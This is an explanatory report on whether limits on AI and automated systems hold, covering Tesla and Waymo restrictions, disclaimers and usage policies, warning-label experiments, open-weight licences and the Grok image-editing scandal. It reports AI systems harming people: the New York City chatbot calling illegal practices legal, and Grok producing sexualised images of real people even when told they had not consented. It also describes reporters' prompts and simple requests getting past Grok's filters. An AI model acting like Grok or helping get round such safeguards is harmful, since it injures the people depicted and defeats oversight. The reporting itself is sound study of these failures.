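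The mix of crash types barely changed after the remedy. If the single-pull setting had prevented many accidental cancellations, for example, crashes involving them should have become a smaller share of the total. But with only 20 crashes, chance could hide a real change, and a remedy that reduced all three types equally would not change the mix.

NHTSA's own tests were also discouraging. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings.

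NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry. Meanwhile, it has been examining Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver's supervision. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that this investigation covers more than 3 million cars and nine incidents, in which one person died and two were injured. NHTSA is investigating whether the software notices when its cameras can't see well and warns the driver in time. NHTSA (2026) is also reviewing an updated version of that detection software and six more recent incidents that may be related. An enforced weather limit depends on this kind of detection, since a car can't apply a fog limit if its sensors miss the fog.

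Outsiders have trouble checking whether crashes happen inside or outside the stated limits. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri interstate in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, which doesn't establish that the system caused the crash. Tesla redacted the account of the crash and the field that records whether the car was within its operating domain.

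### What drivers expect from the name

Drivers may form their expectations from a product's name before they read any warning. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee warns that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about how automated a car is. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they considered safe with five level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the others.

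That survey measured first impressions, not how owners drive. In 2022 the same institute surveyed regular users, and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 53% of Super Cruise users but only 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The names can't fully explain these differences, because "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may shape their expectations more than any name does. Drivers can therefore trust a system too much even when limits on where it operates are enforced, which is one reason to monitor their eyes as well.

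California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla argued that it had always told customers the cars needed supervision. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing broke state law and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department said it would not impose the suspension. Dropping the name may give new buyers a more accurate idea of the product, but it does not change the software in cars already on the road.

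### When one company controls the whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all the level 4 cars it runs. It can bar every car at once from a type of road or weather, and no passenger can override that. Two recalls in 2026 show how well this works.

The first freeway incidents were in Phoenix in April, when six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

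The April restriction seems to have been too narrow. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that it applied to Phoenix, where the fault had appeared, but the weakness was in software that Waymo also used elsewhere. The May restriction gave engineers time to repair the software. Waymo began updating it on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) covered the return of freeway service in an article published in late July.

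While freeway service was paused, surface-street service continued, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Presumably, some passengers made the same trip on slower streets with more junctions and pedestrians, and others took the freeway with a human driver. The restriction kept robotaxis out of freeway construction zones, but its overall effect on safety depends on the risk of those replacement trips, and Waymo's filing doesn't include an estimate of that risk.

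The other recall concerned floods. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy, with a final one still in development. It didn't change how the cars responded to a flood, but it made them less likely to encounter one at high speed.

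On November 18, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but cars still got stuck, including one at a flooded city intersection. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the stranded cars caused traffic jams. The April restriction was aimed at faster roads, where a car can lose control in deep water, so this incident doesn't show that it failed. But even an operator with full control of its fleet has to predict which streets will flood and can be wrong.

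For school buses, Waymo relied on new software instead. Its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog on AI failures. Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter, or if cars passed buses illegally without being cited.

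Waymo could instead keep its cars away from school buses until regulators are satisfied with the software. That would disrupt service far more than avoiding freeways, because buses stop on residential streets all over a city. Waymo would have to close much of its service every school morning and afternoon.

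## Do disclaimers and usage policies change how AI is used?

Waymo can keep its cars off a flooded road because it controls all of them, but most limits on chatbots and similar software are terms written on a web page or in a contract.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The following March the news sites The Markup and THE CITY found that it was describing illegal practices as legal. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

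The page for New York City's chatbot already carried a note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". A city spokesperson quoted by Engadget (2024) defended the chatbot by citing this disclaimer. Within four days of the report, the city had strengthened the wording. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city now called the chatbot "a beta product", asked visitors to check every answer against the linked pages and told them not to use its responses as legal or professional advice.

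The disclaimer ruled out most of what the chatbot was for. The city had promoted the chatbot as a source of trusted information for running a business, but an owner who obeyed the disclaimer would have had to read the city's web pages anyway. The chatbot also contradicted the disclaimer by answering yes when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice. It was still giving false information about city rules that same day.

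Some answers did change. Reporters twice repeated a reader's question about withholding rent and got replies very different from the one the reader had received, which suggests that engineers were altering the software too. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city later improved some answers, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. Any benefit from those later steps can't be credited to the disclaimer.

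In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by February 4, about 22 months after the first report. Nobody appears to have measured how many owners followed its advice before or after the new wording.

### Whisper in hospitals

Whisper, an OpenAI speech-to-text model, sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found wholly invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts they examined. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or a false association.

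OpenAI's documentation advised against relying on Whisper for decisions that a transcription error could seriously distort, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024). But more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla to transcribe medical visits. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* puts the number of visits transcribed at about seven million.

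The 1% figure can't be applied directly to those visits. Many of the speakers in the study had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, and Whisper tends to invent text during pauses. Nabla had also trained its version on medical language. Nabla could argue that writing up a visit isn't a decision, although the next doctor may base a decision on the notes.

Nabla said it used clinicians' corrections and feedback to detect invented text. This method misses any invention that the clinician doesn't notice. The Associated Press also reported that Nabla's tool deleted the original recordings for data safety reasons, so nobody could later check a doubtful sentence against the recording.

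OpenAI's advice against high-risk use was only a recommendation, because it had publicly released Whisper under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use the software for. The advice was also open to interpretation. IT Brew (2024) describes it as advice to use Whisper only "with caution" in high-risk domains. Nabla kept growing after the investigation. In June 2025 it reported about 85,000 clinicians at more than 130 organisations, though that doesn't show how much of its product still ran on Whisper.

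### Face recognition as an "investigative lead"

Police officers ought to be easier to restrict than the public, because their employer can train and discipline them. Many departments use face-recognition software, which compares a picture of a suspect with a database and lists the people who look most similar. The top result may be an innocent person, so departments commonly tell officers to treat a match only as an investigative lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

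In Detroit, a report naming Robert Williams as a possible watch thief stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause to arrest. A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the shop's video. She picked him out, and in January 2020 police wrongfully arrested Williams outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

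The line-up added almost no evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same video with six photos was likely to choose him too. But because the line-up looked like corroboration, an officer could sincerely believe that it followed the rule.

In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face-recognition use. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests across the country. The Post counted departments, not searches, so its figures don't measure how often officers obeyed the rule, but they show that violations weren't confined to Detroit.

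Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and adopted more specific rules. Officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The department also agreed to review its face-recognition cases back to 2017. These are still written rules, but they prohibit the specific mistake that officers made, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

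### OpenAI's rule on legal and medical advice

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI merged its usage policies for different products into one. The merged *Usage policies* (2025) barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Earlier versions had applied a similar rule to developers who built products with OpenAI's models. The merged version applied to everyone, including people using ChatGPT on their own.

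Rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. OpenAI denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health and legal information. Nearly three weeks after the wording changed, ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). The lawyer Oliver Roberts told Bloomberg Government that the new wording was "just a shift in liability", and it was uncertain whether that shift would hold up in court.

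OpenAI's denial makes this an unusually clear example of a restriction that was declared without changing the model. Since the model behaved as before, the new wording could reduce harm only if people asked for less advice or treated the answers more cautiously. OpenAI has a record of how many requests for such advice ChatGPT received before and after October 29, but doesn't seem to have published the comparison.

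OpenAI changed the wording again on November 20, 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2026) now forbids customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids anyone from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The new rule is aimed at businesses that supply advice to other people. A patient who asks ChatGPT how to taper a drug arguably broke the 2025 rule but doesn't appear to break this one.

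That rule seems more honest, since OpenAI was never likely to penalise ordinary users for asking about their health. But the clause no longer offers even nominal protection to somebody who asks for personal advice, so any protection has to come from the model, a filter or a warning. OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't list the change separately, though it may fall under the clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" that the summary mentions.

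### Warnings that disappear from the answers

A chatbot's answer can also include a disclaimer, where the patient is most likely to see it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested how often this happens by sending 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The questions were based on what people search for online. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

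| Year of release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Results for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 none |

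The decline is clear, but the yearly averages depend heavily on which models the team included. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and a single Google model accounts for most of the 2024 average. The team reports a similar decline for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type. With only four models in the 2025 group, the average should be closer to 10%.

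Disclaimers were already rare in 2022 in answers to questions about drug safety and interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in only 0.3% of its answers about medication, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

Chatbots still send people to doctors. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out phrases such as "consult your physician", but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, using 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of 908 answers from four models in July 2025, 881 (97%) indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The advice was also more urgent when the symptoms were more serious. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors was only moderate for some models, but a result as high as 97% probably doesn't depend on borderline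 ratings.

A referral is arguably more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. Neither study followed real patients, so the 97% measures how often the models gave that advice, not how often patients would follow it. Both teams also tested the models through the developer interface, and the consumer apps may add or remove warnings.

The studies also don't establish why disclaimers declined. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win trust. The models were also getting more accurate, and in the image tests, those with better diagnostic accuracy tended to include fewer disclaimers. Whatever the reason, a disclaimer that a model generates can disappear in the next version, unlike fixed text on the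 screen.

### Do people rely less on wrong answers after a warning?

Experiments suggest that warnings change what people think of a chatbot more than what they do with its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to see no label or one of three labels while they discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The team had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One label only identified the chatbot as AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

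The plain AI label, which resembles what some legislators have proposed, had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, small effects by the usual research convention. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they were in the right as people who saw no label (0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations lower, neither statistically significant). They were also about as willing to repair the conflict (0.06 standard deviations higher and 0.01 lower).

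The experiment can't exclude a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right reach 0.19 and 0.20. Still, the gap between trust and behaviour is a practical problem, because a company that only surveyed its users would find that its warning had made them more sceptical and might conclude that it had made them safer.

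In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a warning had no detectable effect on how often medical students switched diagnoses. The 186 students in the trial chose between two possible diagnoses for each of three written cases, then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. Half also saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59).

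This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title implies. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so following ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a mistake. The students also gave its advice little weight even without a notice, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. People who treat a chatbot as a friend may rely on its advice much more. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

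A disclaimer helped in one part of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Four hundred people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. For about a quarter of participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

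On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of three interventions that improved how often people followed good advice relative to bad advice. On the estimates, it made people move less towards the advice (p = 0.03) but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. It didn't significantly improve final accuracy in either task. The conditions favoured careful checking, because participants worked out their own answer first and could earn a small bonus for being right. Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time.

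*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of this kind. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study, it helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

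Making an answer easier to check also seems to work better than warning that it may be wrong. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. For the dosing chatbot, a link to the drug's official tapering instructions would probably protect more patients than a warning about possible mistakes. But adding the link means changing the chatbot's output, which takes more work than editing a policy.

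Warning experts about AI errors, even at length, may not stop them from being misled. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered correct ones. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them.

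These experiments measured whether people follow an answer, not whether they stop asking. In the earlier formula, a warning that makes patients check a schedule before using it lowers the failure rate $p_{\text{out}}$ and leaves the compliance rate $c$ at zero. That would be just as good for the patients as no longer asking, so a company can't judge a warning only by counting the dosing questions it still receives.

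### What a usage policy can do

A policy may be worth having even if users never read it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these policies list prohibited kinds of content and authorise the developer to limit a user's queries or close the account. Without such a clause, a company that cut off a paying customer might breach its contract. Developers also use the same categories to decide what to remove from training data. OpenAI, for example, reported removing some content that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data, so those policies helped shape the model.

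Policies also reach business customers through their lawyers. After the October 2025 change, the law firm Baker Donelson told organisations that OpenAI's tools would work as before and explained what the new terms meant for compliance. A hospital that receives such advice may add a professional review or drop a project, but a patient at home has nobody to read the terms for them. Business customers can also go ahead despite knowing about a warning, as the Whisper case shows.

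Disclaimers and usage policies can also be changed quickly. New York rewrote its disclaimer in days, long before the chatbot's answers were reliable. OpenAI has been slower. Its latest policy changes, announced on October 21, 2026, took effect 30 days later. Its changelog records five updates in 2022 but only four from the start of 2024 to the end of November 2026. A month's notice is reasonable for customers who have to adapt their products, but it is a long wait if the new rule is meant to stop a dangerous use.

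The changelog also shows changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules. Until late 2022 it required developers to register their applications, and for a time they had to wait for approval. It dropped the wait that October and registration in November, and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. This made it easier to build products, but OpenAI would often learn of a forbidden use only after it had begun. The 2026 policy again requires prior approval for a few groups, including services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models.

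Companies do act on their policies. In October 2025 OpenAI said that, since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. These were mainly organised operations, such as propaganda, fraud and hacking campaigns. Account bans suit such cases because the operators return daily and leave a pattern that investigators can recognise.

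But determined users can return after being banned. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on them. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on access from China. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. The roughly 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, so much of the forbidden use took place before Anthropic closed them.

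Neither company's figures include the violations it missed, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. They do show that a policy can support enforcement when the developer monitors its service and the offender needs continued access. The policy loses most of that value if the developer can't see the use.

### Rules for models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, the developer can't monitor or block their use. Users can even retrain the model for a purpose that its licence forbids. The developer may sue for breach of the licence, but only after learning of the breach and identifying someone responsible who is within a court's jurisdiction.

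The terms for Meta's Llama models prohibit military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had used a Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They adapted the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. But Meta had no account to close and couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

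The episode may not have added much to China's military strength, since the training data was small by the standards of the field and the model was already more than a year old. It is better evidence of the licence's limits. A foreign army has little to fear from an American company's contract lawyers, though a large Western business would probably hesitate to break the licence's terms.

Licence terms can also get lost without anyone deciding to defy them. People adapt a downloaded model and publish the result, which others then build into applications. Licences like Llama's require each distributor to pass the terms on, but they often don't. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developers had removed restrictive terms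 by releasing their work under a permissive licence.

Another 2025 study of Hugging Face, by Laufer and colleagues, found the same drift among the models themselves. Adapted versions tended to carry more permissive licences than the originals, often in violation of the original terms. Many of the people who adapted the models may have just picked a familiar licence from a menu. Either way, even a developer who reads the adapted model's licence may find no mention of a use that the original forbade.

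## When do technical limits on an AI system hold?

A block in the software of a hosted service lasts as long as the operator keeps it running, whereas a licence term disappears when somebody republishes the model without it. But the software has to detect which uses to block from indirect signs, such as a birth date that somebody typed, a card number, a sentence or a pattern of pixels. None of these is direct evidence that a user is 15, or that the woman in a photo never agreed to have it edited.

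### What a limit has to recognise

Enforced restrictions differ mainly in which signs they rely on, and each kind tends to go wrong in its own way.

| What the limit depends on | Examples | Typical error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Payment, age estimation, vetting of organisations | An abuser pays, a teenager passes for an adult, or an honest applicant fails the check | The abuser's victims, the teenager, or the applicant |
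| What someone asks for, or what the system produces | Software that screens requests and outputs | It misses a harmful request or blocks a harmless one | The person harmed, or the user with a good reason to ask |
| Where the request comes from | Blocks by country, limits on one app or website | The same model stays available by another route | People harmed through the open route |
| What the system can reach | Removal of tools, web access or network connections | A connection that nobody listed stays open, or a useful one closes | Outsiders whose computers the system reaches, or users who lose a function |

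Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes when a service is large. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors (again, these numbers are invented). The software leaves 10,000 minors with the adult version and moves 45,000 adults to the restricted one. Although it misclassifies only 5.5% of all users, a third of the people it restricts are adults.

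Filters also block some harmless uses and allow some harmful ones. A filter is usually a *classifier*, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Sorting is hardest when what makes a use harmful isn't visible. A picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether or not she agreed to it, so no image classifier can detect missing consent. The operator has to ask for proof of consent or block a wider category that software can recognise, such as every edit that puts a real person in revealing clothes. The wider block protects more people, but it also stops users from making such edits to their own holiday photos.

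Limiting what a system can reach avoids much of the guesswork about users and their requests. A chatbot with no web browser can't open a dangerous page, whatever the user's age, wording or purpose. For such a limit to hold, the operator has to know about every connection the system has. Removing a tool also takes it away from everyone who used it properly.

### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. People could chat with it privately inside X, tag the @Grok account under a post to get a public reply, or use a separate Grok website and app. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button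 to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

Estimates of the harm differ because researchers counted different things. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images that @Grok had generated around the turn of the year. It found that 53% contained people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on five other leading sites for such images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including some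 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI already had restrictions in place. Its usage policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people, classifiers checked requests for certain words, and people who hadn't logged in could send only a limited number of requests. In an earlier privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk. It expected to catch occasional abusers and close their accounts, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that it had not considered what would happen if large numbers of users did the same thing.

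The companies told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that simple, direct requests were enough to get around them. Both may be true of different users, but if simple requests worked, the classifiers were missing the most obvious cases as well as the difficult ones.

### The limit to paying subscribers

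On January 8, 2026, xAI stopped the @Grok account on X from making or editing images for anyone without a paid X subscription. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the separate app remained free. A user blocked on X could therefore still make images in the app without paying.

Verified users, who get that status by subscribing, accounted for 22% of the images in the AI Forensics sample before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, the limit would have cut the number of such images by 78%. But the 22% covers images of every kind, and subscribers may have made a larger or smaller share of the abusive ones. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had repeatedly altered, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her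 were already verified.

The limit's one plausible benefit was that a card on file might help the police identify an abuser. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan, doubted even this because payment details can be false. He added that identification comes after the image exists. Fear of being identified could still deter some people, but nobody appears to have measured that. The price, about $8 a month, was unlikely to deter a determined abuser.

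xAI made a second change to @Grok on the same day. According to the companies, it blocked requests for sexualised images of identifiable people, and on January 14 they extended this block to the private chatbot on X and the separate app, for subscribers and non-subscribers alike. X announced that day that it had "implemented technological measures" against edits showing real people in revealing clothing, Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports.

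By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the public account's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half two weeks earlier, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The content block probably caused most of this drop. A payment limit reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would change the proportion that are sexualised unless subscribers want different images from other users. Publicity may also have contributed by attracting curious users in December or deterring some in January.

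The same update found that people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X. By then, the separate app was supposed to have the new block too.

### What reporters could still make

Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot by uploading photos of themselves and each other fully clothed and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* has their full results.

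| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. The reporters could not always tell why other prompts failed, because Grok sometimes returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else. It described a request as inappropriate only seven times.

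Some prompts in the first round may have reached Grok before the block of January 14 was fully working. The second round, two weeks later, is better evidence about the block, and two thirds of its prompts still succeeded. According to The Independent, Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second round came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

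The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how well Grok blocked those. They also chose the prompts themselves, so the 67% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users succeeded. But they sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. This shows that it was technically possible in January 2026 to build a limit that refused these requests. Grok's failure is harder to excuse because the reporters had told it that the person didn't consent, which an image classifier can't work out from a photo.

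Reuters also found that the public @Grok account was no longer producing as many sexualised pictures. An image posted under a woman's own photo reaches her followers and colleagues at once, while one made in the private chatbot or the app reaches other people only if the user shares it. The limit on the public account therefore controlled automatic distribution, but it did not stop someone from making the picture elsewhere and passing it around an office, which was one of the scenarios the reporters described to Grok.

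xAI had treated the routes as interchangeable when it assessed the risks. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok needed no separate assessment because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The office disagreed, since the public account shared each image with everybody who could see the thread. The same model can do different amounts of harm through different interfaces, so a company has to assess each one, and a fix for the most harmful interface may still leave a serious problem on the others.

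### What regulators and a court found

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Reuters was running its first tests at the time.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other, so the regulator, Ofcom, could investigate images on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act generally excludes pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. A company that improved only the public account would therefore have improved the part that Ofcom could examine.

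In the Netherlands, the nonprofit Offlimits took X and xAI to court, where xAI said it had had strict safeguards since January 20. On March 9, the companies wrote to Offlimits denying that Grok could still generate sexual abuse material. That same day, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, Offlimits uploaded one photo of a real person and Grok produced a sexualised video without checking for consent. The court also noted that xAI claimed both that child abuse images were now impossible to generate and that no safeguard could be 100% effective.

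xAI had a point about safeguards, because a classifier that never fails doesn't exist. At the hearing its lawyers argued that the company could not stop all abuse and listed the restriction to paid subscribers among its safeguards, the Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports. But a single success by a claimant who had every reason to try tells us little about the failure rate, so xAI could have answered it with evidence that successes were rare. It did not persuade the judges. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, writes that the companies had failed to demonstrate that their measures were effective. On March 26 the court banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

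That ruling shows a weakness in country-based limits. In January X had announced extra restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". Such restrictions normally depend on where the user is, but the person in the photo may live somewhere else. A block on Dutch users would not protect a Dutch woman whose photo someone uploads in Texas. Offlimits (2026) argues that since Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live, only removing the function worldwide would comply with the ruling.

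Canada's privacy commissioner asked X and xAI for figures. X said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the commissioner's office objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. Half the pace estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate would still be more than 130,000 images a day, although X may have been counting something much narrower. xAI supplied no figures to show whether its changes had worked on the separate app. The office also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures after starting their crisis procedure on December 28.

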